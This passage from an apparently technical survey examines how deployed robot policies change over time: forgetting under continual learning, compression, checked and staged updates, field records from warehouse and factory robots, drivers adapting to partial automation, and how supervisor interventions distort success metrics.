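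Replay means mixing some recordings of earlier tasks into the training for each new one. Zhu and colleagues kept old recordings equal to 20% of one task's data and drew one training batch in five from them. This raised the average to 97.2 in both sequences. Keeping only about one recording per earlier task still limited the average loss to 9 points. The replay policy's lead over the separate policies is harder to interpret, because the replay policy was trained for six times as many steps as each separate policy.

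The same settings worked less well when one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated. Training on a one-arm task taught the policy to leave the other arm idle, which weakened its two-arm skills. The team fixed most of the damage by replaying old recordings more often and favouring the two-arm ones.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. GR00T N1.5, a large pretrained VLA, forgot far less than a small policy trained from scratch, and simple replay sometimes prevented forgetting entirely. Zhu and colleagues object that simulated tasks resemble one another, may overlap with the pretraining data, and often use scaling values calculated from the whole sequence, including tasks the robot hasn't reached yet. These objections are reasonable, but the two papers also used different models, so comparing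 them doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from simulation. Both papers found that a small amount of replay works well.

Scaling also mattered here. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's scaling values for every later task. In one alternative, they trained each task with its own values but ran them all with the first task's, which is close to Tai's mismatch on a physical robot with its cameras on. This did worse, but the training also differed, so the mismatch may not explain the whole gap.

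Forgetting can go unnoticed for a long time because engineers tend to test an update on the task it was meant to improve. Suppose the vendor retrains the warehouse arm on film-wrapped boxes in September and the arm gets worse at picking soft bags. If few bags arrive until December, the arm's overall success rate will fall three months after the update, and warehouse staff will probably blame the change in goods.

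### Compressing the model

Developers often compress a policy so that it fits on the robot's own computer, usually by quantisation, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reports that a 2-bit version of π0.5 succeeded in 58 of 75 trials on a physical Piper arm, compared with 59 for the full version. The 2-bit version's weights took up 1.58 GB instead of 6.47 GB, and it computed each batch of movements in 74.6 milliseconds instead of 81.6. In *ActQuant* (2026), a 3-bit version of the same model succeeded in 75.0% of trials on a UR3 arm, compared with 77.5% for the full version.

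These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. With 75 trials per version, the first result is consistent with a true loss of up to about 14 points, which is more than the entire drop in performance at the warehouse.

How developers compress the model also affects how well the robot performs. *LoopQ* (2026), a benchmark that timed compressed VLAs on three processors, concludes that the processor determines their speed and the compression method determines their success. *Lite VLA* (2025) describes a model on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, where 4-bit compression cut the time for one computation from 18 minutes to about 2. But compressing the output layer made the output unstable, so the developers left that layer at full precision. *Physical AI* warns that compression that works for reaching may fail when the robot inserts a part, and recommends repeating a fixed set of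 tests after any such change.

### Whether a deployed robot should keep learning

Fixed policies can go out of date. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues for never stopping training wherever a system still receives a score that shows how well it is doing. It gives four reasons why conditions never stay fixed: the system's own actions change what it meets next, its surroundings and hardware change, people change its goals, and new situations arise that training didn't cover.

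In one experiment, a program applies torque to keep a simulated hinged rod upright while friction increases as if the hinge were rusting. The program that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance over 250,000 steps, while frozen copies, which had stopped learning, got worse as the friction increased. When the friction stayed constant, the copies frozen later did just as well as the learner. This is clear evidence that learning can compensate for wear in a very simple machine. But the program received an exact score at every step, and applying more torque didn't damage the hinge.

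*Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a machine that needs repair. If a camera mount is loose, someone should tighten it and recalibrate the camera. More training makes sense when the robot sees a new kind of object correctly but repeatedly fails to handle it.

The example of the warehouse's gripper pads supports part of each side's argument. To hold a 1 kg box between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of about 9.8/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. Suppose the gripper can press with at most 20 newtons, and μ starts at 0.8 and falls as the pads wear. Fresh pads then need about 6 newtons. A fixed policy that always uses 10 newtons starts dropping boxes when μ falls below 0.49. A policy that keeps learning can press harder as the pads wear and hold the boxes until μ reaches about 0.25. Its success rate therefore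 stays up for much longer, as Behdin and colleagues would expect.

If the policy learns to make up for worn gripper pads by gripping harder, the success rate no longer reveals the wear. The stronger grip probably wears the pads faster, and once the gripper reaches its maximum force, the policy can't compensate by gripping harder. When a technician fits new pads, the policy may still press with nearly 20 newtons and crush boxes that need only 6. The success rate would then fall just after the repair, and the new pads would look like the cause.

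Slippery packaging film is different because repairing the robot won't change it. If the film will stay in use, the policy should learn to handle it.

Behdin and colleagues accept that a degrading sensor can corrupt the score a system learns from, so they limit their argument to scores that people can trust. But even a trustworthy score wouldn't reveal wear on the gripper pads, because the arm really is holding the boxes. The remaining disagreement is over who decides when to update. Behdin and colleagues want the learner to decide, whereas the survey recommends that engineers diagnose the cause first and test the new policy before release. The survey's approach is safer for machines with parts that wear. The two commercial successes that Behdin and colleagues describe in most detail, a code-completion tool and a system that matches drivers with passengers, are both software without such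 parts. The warehouse could also log its grip force, since a steady rise would reveal wear that doesn't show up in the success rate.

### Updates with and without checks

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to check updates before adopting them. In the team's system, Robo-COP, a language model controls the robot by combining ready-made motions with calls to the policy π0.5, and keeps notes on what has worked. The team compared three versions on ten simulated tasks. The first kept π0.5 frozen but continued to update its notes. The second retrained π0.5 every 30 attempts and always used the result. The third, the full Robo-COP, decided when to retrain and adopted a new policy only if it passed a trial. After 100 attempts per task, the team froze all three versions and tested them on 50 new starting arrangements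 per task.

The frozen version succeeded in 64.8% of these tests, the version with unchecked updates in 65.8%, and Robo-COP in 73.8%. Robo-COP had rejected 5 of its 12 candidate policies. Retraining appeared to help considerably when updates were checked, but barely helped on average when they were not.

The results for individual tasks make this less certain. The table covers the six tasks on which Robo-COP adopted a new policy.

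| Task | Frozen policy | Robo-COP |
|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 6% | 60% |
| Recycle cups | 34% | 66% |
| Recycle cans and other items | 30% | 50% |
| Return a misplaced object | 92% | 86% |
| Pick the biggest fruit | 90% | 76% |
| Take bananas out of a bin | 90% | 72% |

Robo-COP did better on the three tasks where the frozen version usually failed and worse on the three where it usually succeeded. Without the block-sorting task, its average advantage falls from 9.0 to 4.0 points. The frozen version scored 61% on that task while it was learning, so its later drop to 6% may be due more to bad notes than to an outdated policy. On another task, Robo-COP gained 30 points without adopting any new policy. Each version went through the learning phase only once per task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the updates from luck and differences in the notes.

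The checks can also miss a bad update. One requires the new policy's success rate over up to 25 attempts to be no more than ten percentage points below the old policy's recent rate. An update that lowered the true rate from 95% to 83%, as in the warehouse, would still pass this check more than a third of the time. Robo-COP has other checks, including one for skills that earlier updates added, but three of its six final policies still scored lower than the frozen version.

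On three tasks with a physical robot, average success was 50.0% with Robo-COP and 38.3% with the frozen version. The whole difference came from one task, where successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 20 after an update. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 18. On another task, Robo-COP did not retrain. When the researchers forced an update and skipped the checks, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 without the update.

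Updating the policy can also make the system's notes wrong. If the old policy kept failing to grasp a red block, the notes may contain advice to use a ready-made motion instead, and the language model will then never try the new policy on the block, even though it can now grasp it. Robo-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after each update. It does the same after rejecting a candidate, because notes about the candidate's failures would otherwise discourage use of the old policy. The players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game had a similar problem when an update made what they had learned about the adviser's errors out of date.

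None of these experiments included wear, so they don't test the survey's main warning.

### Releasing an update in stages

When an update reaches every robot at once, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed that week. *Physical AI* recommends a staged release, in which a small group of robots gets the new version while others keep the old one for comparison. The group should cover the different types of hardware and work in the fleet. Engineers set the pass marks beforehand, include repeated cycles with warm motors in the tests, and extend the release only after enough testing.

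Suppose the warehouse has fresh pads and the film-wrapped boxes arrive in the same week as the update. In the invented figures from the theory section, arms with the new version fall from 95% to 92%, and arms with the old version fall from 95% to 94%. Both groups handled the same film in the same building with the same staff, so the one-point loss they share is not due to the update. The update accounts for the other two points lost by the arms with the new version. If we compared those arms only with their previous week, we would wrongly attribute all three points to the update.

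This reasoning works only if the two groups would otherwise have performed alike. If the vendor updates its newest arms first, their fresh pads will make the update look better than it is. Choosing arms at random within each gripper type and pad age helps prevent this. Another option is a switchback test, which alternates between policies over time, as Behdin and colleagues describe at the ride company Lyft. A warehouse could alternate versions on the same arm, so that both run with the same pads and camera.

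The result also applies only to conditions like those of the trial. The same update causes a drop of eight points with worn pads but only two with fresh pads, so a trial on arms with fresh pads would miss most of the drop that occurs with worn ones.

An average over the whole fleet can hide a serious drop in performance on one type of robot. Suppose 80 arms have gripper A, 20 have gripper B, and all of them succeed in 90% of picks. An update raises the rate to 94% for gripper A and lowers it to 80% for gripper B. The fleet average rises to 91.2%, even though the arms with gripper B now fail twice as often. This could happen if the new version used scaling values that suit only gripper A. *Physical AI* recommends separating the results by configuration. In this case, the vendor would then see that gripper B should stay on the old version.

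## Records from robots at work

Outsiders rarely see a fleet's results separated by gripper or by robot. Companies usually publish totals for the whole deployment, such as hours worked or parts loaded, and they usually do the counting themselves. Most humanoid robots don't yet do the kind of work that would produce such records. According to a Counterpoint market report quoted in Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, but only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics.

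### 100,000 attempts, sorted by movement

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), one of the more detailed records, describes Amazon robots that put new stock onto shelves in a large warehouse. Each shelving unit has many small compartments, with elastic bands across the front to keep items from falling out. The robot pulls the bands aside and slides the item in. If there isn't enough room, it first sweeps the items already there to one side with a thin metal plank. The robots have stowed more than 500,000 items, and human annotators checked the outcome of the latest 100,000 attempts.

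| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | With a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| No stow, but the robot kept hold of the item | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Sweeps made up about a fifth of the attempts. If fuller shelves doubled that share, the overall success rate would fall from 85.9% to 81.1%, even if the success rate for each type of movement stayed the same. An engineer who saw only the overall rate might start looking for a worn part.

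Of the 4,830 defects, 3,767 were items that fell to the floor. The most common cause, failing to open the elastic bands completely, accounted for only 19% of the falls, so no single repair would prevent most of them. When the robot placed items into free space, its failures came mainly from calibration errors and uncertainty about the item's shape and position in the gripper. A camera that slowly shifted on its mount would add to the calibration errors, but one batch of results can't show whether those errors were increasing.

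### Success per attempt and time between stops

When Amazon's robot fails to stow an item but keeps hold of it, it loses 18 to 20 seconds and puts the item back in the queue without human help. If the item falls, someone eventually has to pick it up. In March 2025, the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour. At that pace, a robot that dropped items in 3.77% of attempts would leave about ten on the floor every hour. Both outcomes count as failures in a success rate, although their consequences are very different.

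A success rate also does not measure speed. In *From Pixels to Shelf*, Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025) tested a shelf-stocking robot in a mock supermarket. It succeeded in 98% of 724 pick-and-place operations, but they concluded that human workers performed better and cost less.

Laboratory tests usually reset the scene after each attempt, whereas at work the end of one attempt is the start of the next. Errors can therefore compound across attempts as well as within them. *Habilis-β* (2026), by the company Tommoro Robotics, reports that policies with high success rates on single attempts quickly got worse when they repeated a task without resets. The company therefore runs a robot continuously, typically for an hour, and calculates two measures:

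tasks per hour = N / (T / 3,600)

mean time between interventions = T / K

T is the length of the run in seconds, N is the number of tasks completed, and K is the number of interventions. An intervention here means that the robot exceeded a task's time limit and needed a reset, or that an operator stopped it.

A robot that succeeds in 99% of its attempts still fails once an hour on average if it makes 100 attempts per hour of running, or one every 36 seconds. If a person takes five minutes to restart it after each failure, it completes 99 tasks every 65 minutes, or about 91 an hour. Someone looking after ten such robots would spend around three quarters of the working day restarting them. The chance of an eight-hour run without a failure is about 1 in 3,000, and the robot would need a success rate of 99.91% to raise that chance to 50%.

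More generally, the average running time between interventions is c / (p × q), where c is the time per attempt, p is the chance of failure and q is the share of failures that need a person. The hypothetical warehouse arm makes a pick every 12 seconds. If one failure in 20 needs a person, the arm runs for an average of 80 minutes between interventions at its original success rate of 95%, but for less than 24 minutes once the rate falls to 83%. A drop of about an eighth in the success rate therefore means that staff have to help more than three times as often.

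Neither tasks per hour nor mean time between interventions is enough on its own, because a faster robot reaches its next mistake sooner. In Tommoro's simulated test, its own policy completed 572.6 tasks an hour and π0.5 completed 120.5, but their mean times between interventions were closer, at 39.2 and 30.5 seconds. Tommoro's policy completed about six tasks per intervention, and π0.5 completed about one. On a physical humanoid doing logistics work, Tommoro's policy completed 124 tasks in an hour with about 26 interventions, compared with 19 tasks and 78 interventions for π0.5.

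TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the carmaker's humanoid reached a 98% success rate at loading nuts, one percentage point below human workers. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, gives a cycle time of 76 seconds and notes that the robots still needed human help. At that pace, the robot would fail roughly once an hour, compared with once every two hours at the human rate of 99%.

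### Long shifts with few figures on stops

The longest deployment among these records lasted 11 months. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes humanoids that loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture at BMW's Spartanburg plant. Figure reports that they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. At ten hours a shift, that is about 125 shifts, or roughly six months of working days. The rest of the 11 months presumably went on testing and preparation.

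Figure set three targets: a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. It doesn't report whether the robots met the last two. Its totals average about 24 cycles an hour, whereas continuous work at the target pace would give 43. The robots may have been slow, stopped often, or waited for the welding line. The accuracy target is looser than the intervention target. In a ten-hour shift at 24 cycles an hour, a robot could misplace parts in two cycles and still exceed 99%, but a person would have to step in if the robot couldn't correct them itself.

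AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoids, ran a much shorter test in a busier setting. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six of its robots worked for 24 hours in an open convenience store in Shanghai. The company counted 1,730 tasks, but TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) lists 683 of these as customer greetings. The other 1,047 included fetching goods, making coffee and clearing tables. If one robot did all the greeting, the other five averaged about nine tasks an hour each. That rate is a weak measure of their ability, because they may have had few orders to fill overnight.

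Two of the six robots failed AGIBOT's own assessment. The restocking robot couldn't keep up with the store. The cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin during the night, left its planned route and went out of the shop. A ten-minute trial would probably have missed this second failure because the bin would have been empty at the start.

AGIBOT told Gasgoo that it tracked how often people took over, how long the robots took to recover and how much of the time they were available. The reported results include none of these figures, and TechSpot points out that the robots' need for charging, maintenance or human help is also unknown. We therefore can't calculate the trial's mean time between interventions.

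Xiaomi's eight-hour shift has the same problem. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) repeats the company's statement that its robot sorted side covers for car consoles, met the day's production requirement and corrected its own errors. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions two robots and doubts about how much autonomy the company's video shows. According to Neely's *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (2026), Xiaomi declined to give the number of parts.

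In July, the success rate at this station was 90%, which would mean about 38 failures in eight hours at one attempt every 76 seconds. By November, either the robots had become much more accurate, they had learned to recover from most of their mistakes, or people were helping them.

### What stopped the robots

The best source here for a detailed log of faults is a training run reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). In it, 96 AGIBOT robots of the model used in the shop practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, while a shared policy learned from their attempts. They completed 9,834 episodes in just under seven hours of operation on one day.

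The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Of these, 19 began with a computer or the network, 9 with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and 2 with a robot that wasn't ready to run. Hardware faults lasted a median of 8 minutes, but one lasted 72. A new fault or group of faults began somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The robots lost only 1.3% of their total time to faults because the rest of the fleet kept working.

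These figures amount to one fault per 22 hours of operation for each robot, but the faults were not independent. Four robots stopped within two minutes of one another when their host memory ran out, and none returned to service that day. A maintenance crew that examined the four robots one by one could easily miss the shared cause.

The 22 hours is also much longer than the time between human actions. Staff recorded the outcome and reset the scene after each episode, about every four minutes for each robot, so a fleet with few faults can still need a lot of labour.

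Some robots completed only 45 episodes, and one completed 222. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes, while robots 6 and 7 mostly failed. The difference might come from the arm, its calibration, the table or the person who reset the scene. The team could narrow down the cause by swapping robots between tables. If the same robots still failed at their new tables, the table and the staff would be unlikely causes.

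Differences between robots also matter when engineers use data from one robot to improve a policy for all of them. In another of the team's experiments, a policy for assembling a stool succeeded in 76 of 120 trials on two test robots. It succeeded in only 2 after further training with human corrections collected on a single other robot, but in 96 when the corrections came from four robots. The team suggests that the first retrained policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A vendor that retrains its software on data from a single warehouse arm could therefore make the rest of the fleet perform worse.

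Figure says the forearm was the top hardware failure point in its robots at BMW. The forearm had little space for electronics and was hard to cool, and it contained a circuit board that passed signals to the wrist motors. Figure removed this board and the moving cables from its next robot. The failure record is useful evidence about which part to redesign, but Figure doesn't give the number of failures or the number of robots, so outsiders can't tell how long a forearm typically lasted.

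Some robots fail as soon as they reach the workplace, before they have had time to wear. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting π0.5 to a packing job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to take a transparent bag from a pile, put it into a box beside the product and press it down so that the box could close. The bag contained a manual and a cable.

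The team collected about 900 episodes at a mock station in a laboratory, then another 2,535 during about two weeks in the factory. To reduce variation, the team installed extra lights and fixtures that held the box and bin in place. It started with small, tidy piles and moved on to harder ones only when the policy reached a 70% success rate.

In the final tests, the policy tried to empty bins of 30 bags. The team reports that the policy's success rates "did not meet expectations" but doesn't give them. The percentages reported for each type of error are consistent with 13 failures in each of the two hardest trials, or a 57% success rate, but also with 26 failures in each.

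In 65% of the failed episodes in those trials, some of the bag's contents remained on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag. These categories don't always show the cause of the failure. In some episodes, for example, the bag didn't go fully into the box because the robot had grasped it at a bad angle. The Siemens team traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag or box. An engineer working only from the list of errors might spend weeks on the insertion movement when a better camera position would help more.

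### What totals and selected jobs hide

An overall success rate can't show drift. Suppose the warehouse arm succeeds in 89% of its picks over six months. Its success rate may have stayed at 89% throughout or fallen steadily from 95% to 83%. The table shows how much detail each record gives about changes over time.

| Record | Period | Who counted | Detail over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, stowing | Latest 100,000 attempts | Tracking software and human annotators | Totals for each type of movement |
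| Figure, car factory | 11 months | Figure | Totals |
| 96-robot training run | One day | The research team | Start and end times of episodes and faults |
| Siemens, packing | About two weeks on site | The project team | Three final trials |
| AGIBOT, shop | 24 hours | AGIBOT | Totals for each type of task |
| Xiaomi, nut loading | Four months | Xiaomi | Two success rates |
| Xiaomi, sorting | Eight hours | Xiaomi | No count of parts |

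None of these records follows a fleet month by month. Xiaomi's nut-loading figures come closest. The success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% over four months, but engineers were improving the system throughout, and two readings aren't enough to separate the effect of wear from the effect of their improvements. A two-point loss from wear and a gain of almost ten points from improvements would have produced the same result.

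Operators also decide which jobs a robot gets. At Amazon, a person checks each incoming item and holds back those that don't suit the robot, such as liquids. The company designed the system to handle 80% of the warehouse's items. This makes it harder to compare the robots' 224 items an hour with the average of 243 for people on the same floor. The software also chooses from up to 32 waiting items and 52 compartments, and if nothing fits, it sends the shelving unit away without recording a failed attempt. Amazon could therefore raise the success rate by making the software more cautious, but this would leave the shelves emptier.

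Withdrawing difficult jobs can make a deteriorating robot appear to improve. Suppose 30% of the items a robot arm handles in a warehouse are soft bags and the rest are boxes. The arm succeeds with 80% of the bags and 95% of the boxes, or 90.5% overall. The manager then gives all the bags to human workers. Over the next few months, the gripper pads wear and the success rate for boxes falls to 92%. The arm's published success rate has risen from 90.5% to 92%, although it has become worse at handling boxes.

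Changes in the people who run the robots can also have a large effect on results. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six people packed the phone box by controlling robots remotely, making 20 attempts each. The best two each succeeded 19 times, and the worst succeeded 5 times. If operators gain practice during a deployment, or a skilled one leaves, the results may change even if the robot doesn't. Staff who work beside a robot may also learn to prepare its work in ways that logs don't record.

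Finally, companies choose what to publish and when. Figure released its totals as it retired the robots and moved to a new model, while AGIBOT broadcast its trial to more than two million viewers. Regulators can make the operators of self-driving cars report crashes, but warehouses can usually keep failures such as dropped boxes private. Some companies do publish unflattering results. AGIBOT disclosed two failed robots, and Siemens described a disappointing trial. But a company whose robots performed badly has a reason to stay quiet, so the published records probably overstate how well robots perform in service.

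### Randomised tests inside a working fleet

A company can remove some of these problems with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each job to one of two versions of a system. Hudson and colleagues ran one at a single Amazon workstation to compare two programs for matching items to compartments. The old program ranked the movements by their past success and put the largest item into the smallest suitable space. The new one used a trained model to predict each match's chance of success and how long it would take. The system randomly assigned each arriving shelving unit to one of the two programs.

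The old program averaged 307.6 items an hour over 695 shelving units, and the new one averaged 326 items an hour over 227 units. If the new program had been no better, chance would have produced a gap this large less than one time in 100. Both programs used the same arm, cameras and staff during the same period, so wear or a change in stock should have affected them about equally.

A before-and-after comparison would have been much weaker, as Amazon's own records show. The old program stowed 224 items an hour across the robots in March 2025 but 307.6 in the test. Because the program was the same both times, something else must explain the difference of about 84 items an hour, possibly different stock, fuller shelves or a different way of counting hours. That difference is more than four times the new program's gain of 18, so a similar shift in conditions could easily have hidden or exaggerated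 the improvement.

An A/B test can also show that an update reduces one kind of error but increases another. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, compared two versions of the software that decides where a suction gripper should hold a package. Each version made a million picks at test stations that resemble those in Amazon's working fleet. The new version reduced missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80% but increased picks of more than one package from 0.84% to 0.89%. Per million picks, that is about 4,300 fewer misses and 500 more multiple picks. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error. A missed package may stay on the conveyor for another attempt, or it may fall beside the conveyor and block the station until a person arrives.

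The confidence intervals Li and colleagues report look too narrow. The interval for the old version's missed picks runs from 2.23% to 2.23%, but a million independent picks would give a margin of about 0.03 percentage points either side. The drop of 0.43 points is still far too large to be due to chance, and with so many picks, even the increase of 0.05 points is probably real.

Randomisation works only for changes a company can assign. Amazon can choose a program for each shelving unit, and a warehouse can choose which arms get new pads, but neither can give half its robots last year's packaging if the supplier has stopped making it. The two versions being compared can also affect each other. In the stowing test, both programs drew on the same queue of items. If the new program took the items that were easiest to place, it may have left harder ones for the old program, which would exaggerate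 the new program's advantage.

Amazon also uses randomness when collecting training data. In up to 5% of cases while gathering data for the new program, the robot tried a tighter fit than usual or chose its movement at random. Without these trials, nearly all the records would show large items going into the smallest space that could hold them, and engineers would have little evidence about other choices. The trials also provide the examples required for importance weighting.

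The stowing test was also short. Its 922 shelving units, at an average of eight items each, amount to about a day of work for one robot. Hudson and colleagues note that the new program needs fresh training data whenever the robot's movements change, so its advantage could shrink over time. To find out, Amazon would have to keep assigning a random share of its shelving units to the old program for months.

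## Field studies of how people adapt to a robot

Researchers can't randomly assign habits to people who work beside a robot, the way Amazon can assign software to its workstations. Over weeks, these people may give the robot harder jobs, clear things out of its way, watch it less closely or learn how to silence its alarms. The most detailed measurements of such habits come from cars with partial automation, which controls speed and steering while a driver supervises and stays responsible.

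### Learning the timing of an alarm

In September 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, published two studies of these drivers, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation before as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on.

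Autopilot monitored the driver's attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car showed a silent reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
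| Reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Escalated alerts fell by 64%, but video from inside the cars suggests that drivers were not paying more attention. In the seconds around each reminder, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time in week 4 than in week 1, and looked away from the road for 9 points more. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. An engineer who tracked only the escalated alerts might mistake the fall for an improvement in attention.

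Part of this shift could be harmless. Many reminders came up while a driver was holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect, and drivers may have learned to avoid these false alarms. In the table, reminders with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, but reminders with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. This rough comparison suggests that the false alarms can't explain most of the change.

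The study by Mueller and colleagues has three limitations. They analysed behaviour only around alerts, so they can't say how attention changed over whole trips. The drivers were also still getting used to an unfamiliar car. Finally, the number of lockouts varied widely between drivers, with one driver accounting for 12 of the 16 and ten having none.

### Distraction in three groups of Volvo drivers

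In the second study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 volunteers around Boston each borrowed a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway driving time the drivers spent on tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

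| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before both updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B, between the updates | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C, after both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were less careful. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

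Some of these figures are based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours. Their odds of being distracted with it rose by a factor of 4.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.8. For group A the factor was 3.3, and the interval just includes no change. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported an earlier analysis of group A, which found that after a month drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. The 2024 analysis puts the odds ratio at 17. But group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in the second fortnight, so the ratio is based on roughly four minutes of hands-free driving.

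Not every study finds that attention drops. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* tested drivers before and after a period of everyday use and measured a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, which may mean they were watching the road more closely. Both results could be right, because people may supervise carefully on a test drive with a researcher's protocol but do other things, such as eating, on the way to work.

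### When the novelty fades

Robots in homes and public places often lose users before anyone can study how those users adapt. In *Faulty Coffees*, Wilson, Hastie and colleagues (2026) put a robot barista in a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England, for five weeks. They had designed it to keep people interested, but few residents came back after a first try. The robot also broke down and was hard for some residents to use, which may partly explain its unpopularity. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) found that families generally used a robot at home less as the novelty wore off, though they kept up the main activities better than extras such as jokes and dances.

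A robot that hasn't changed can look more reliable when people use it less. Suppose a home robot fails at 10% of requests. A family that makes 40 requests in the first week and ten in the eighth sees weekly failures fall from four to one. Dividing failures by requests corrects this, but only if the same people keep using the robot. If it succeeds 90% of the time in half the homes and 60% in the rest, and the families with the lower success rate get disappointed and stop using it, the average success rate rises from 75% to 90%.

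People who keep using a robot may also change what they ask of it. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), six blind people used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum in three sessions over three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could press a button to make the robot ask people to move or help, or they could deal with it themselves, for instance by pushing the obstacle aside. At first they tried the functions out of curiosity. Later they left more of the talking to the robot in noisy or crowded places but still spoke for themselves in quiet ones.

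This habit leaves the robot with the harder part of the job, so its success rate can drop even when nothing is wrong with it. The success rate of Amazon's stowing robots would likewise drop if fuller shelves required more sweeps. When a user pushes an obstacle aside, the robot can seem more successful than it is, because its log may show only a short stop and then a clear path.

The museum study can't show what happens when users change their wording, because each button sent a fixed request. In simulation, rewording did much more harm on some tasks than on others.

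### Interventions as help and as measurement

A supervisor who takes over from a robot may prevent a failure, but then no one can observe whether the robot would have failed. The number of interventions therefore depends on how bad things have to look before the supervisor acts.

People differ in when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in at obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts gave it more time to recover. People also intervene when they don't need to. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to intervene when its progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

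The warehouse arm, after its success rate has fallen to 83%, illustrates how much the threshold matters. Of 1,000 picks, 170 would fail if nobody intervened. A supervisor who steps in late catches 20% of those failures and interrupts 1% of the good picks. One who steps in early catches 80% of the failures and interrupts 10% of the good picks. This example assumes that every intervention saves the item.

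| | Steps in late | Steps in early |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 42 | 219 |
| Dropped items | 136 | 34 |
| Failure rate, counting interventions as successes | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Failure rate, leaving out picks with interventions | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| Failure rate, counting interventions as failures | 17.8% | 25.3% |

The arm is the same in both columns, with a true failure rate of 17%. The early supervisor makes it look about three or four times as reliable under the first two scoring rules, but worse under the third.

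A change in the supervisor's threshold for stepping in can completely hide a decline in the arm's performance from the record of dropped items. Suppose the arm's true failure rate was 5% in March, when the supervisor stepped in late, and dropped items were logged in 4.0% of picks. By June the true rate is 17%, but the supervisor has learned to step in early, and the logged rate is 3.4%. Interventions have risen from about 20 per 1,000 picks to 219, which could mean a worse arm or a more nervous supervisor. Growing trust can instead make an unchanged arm look worse. If a supervisor who steps in early starts to look up from other work less often, dropped items can rise from 3.4% to 13.6%.

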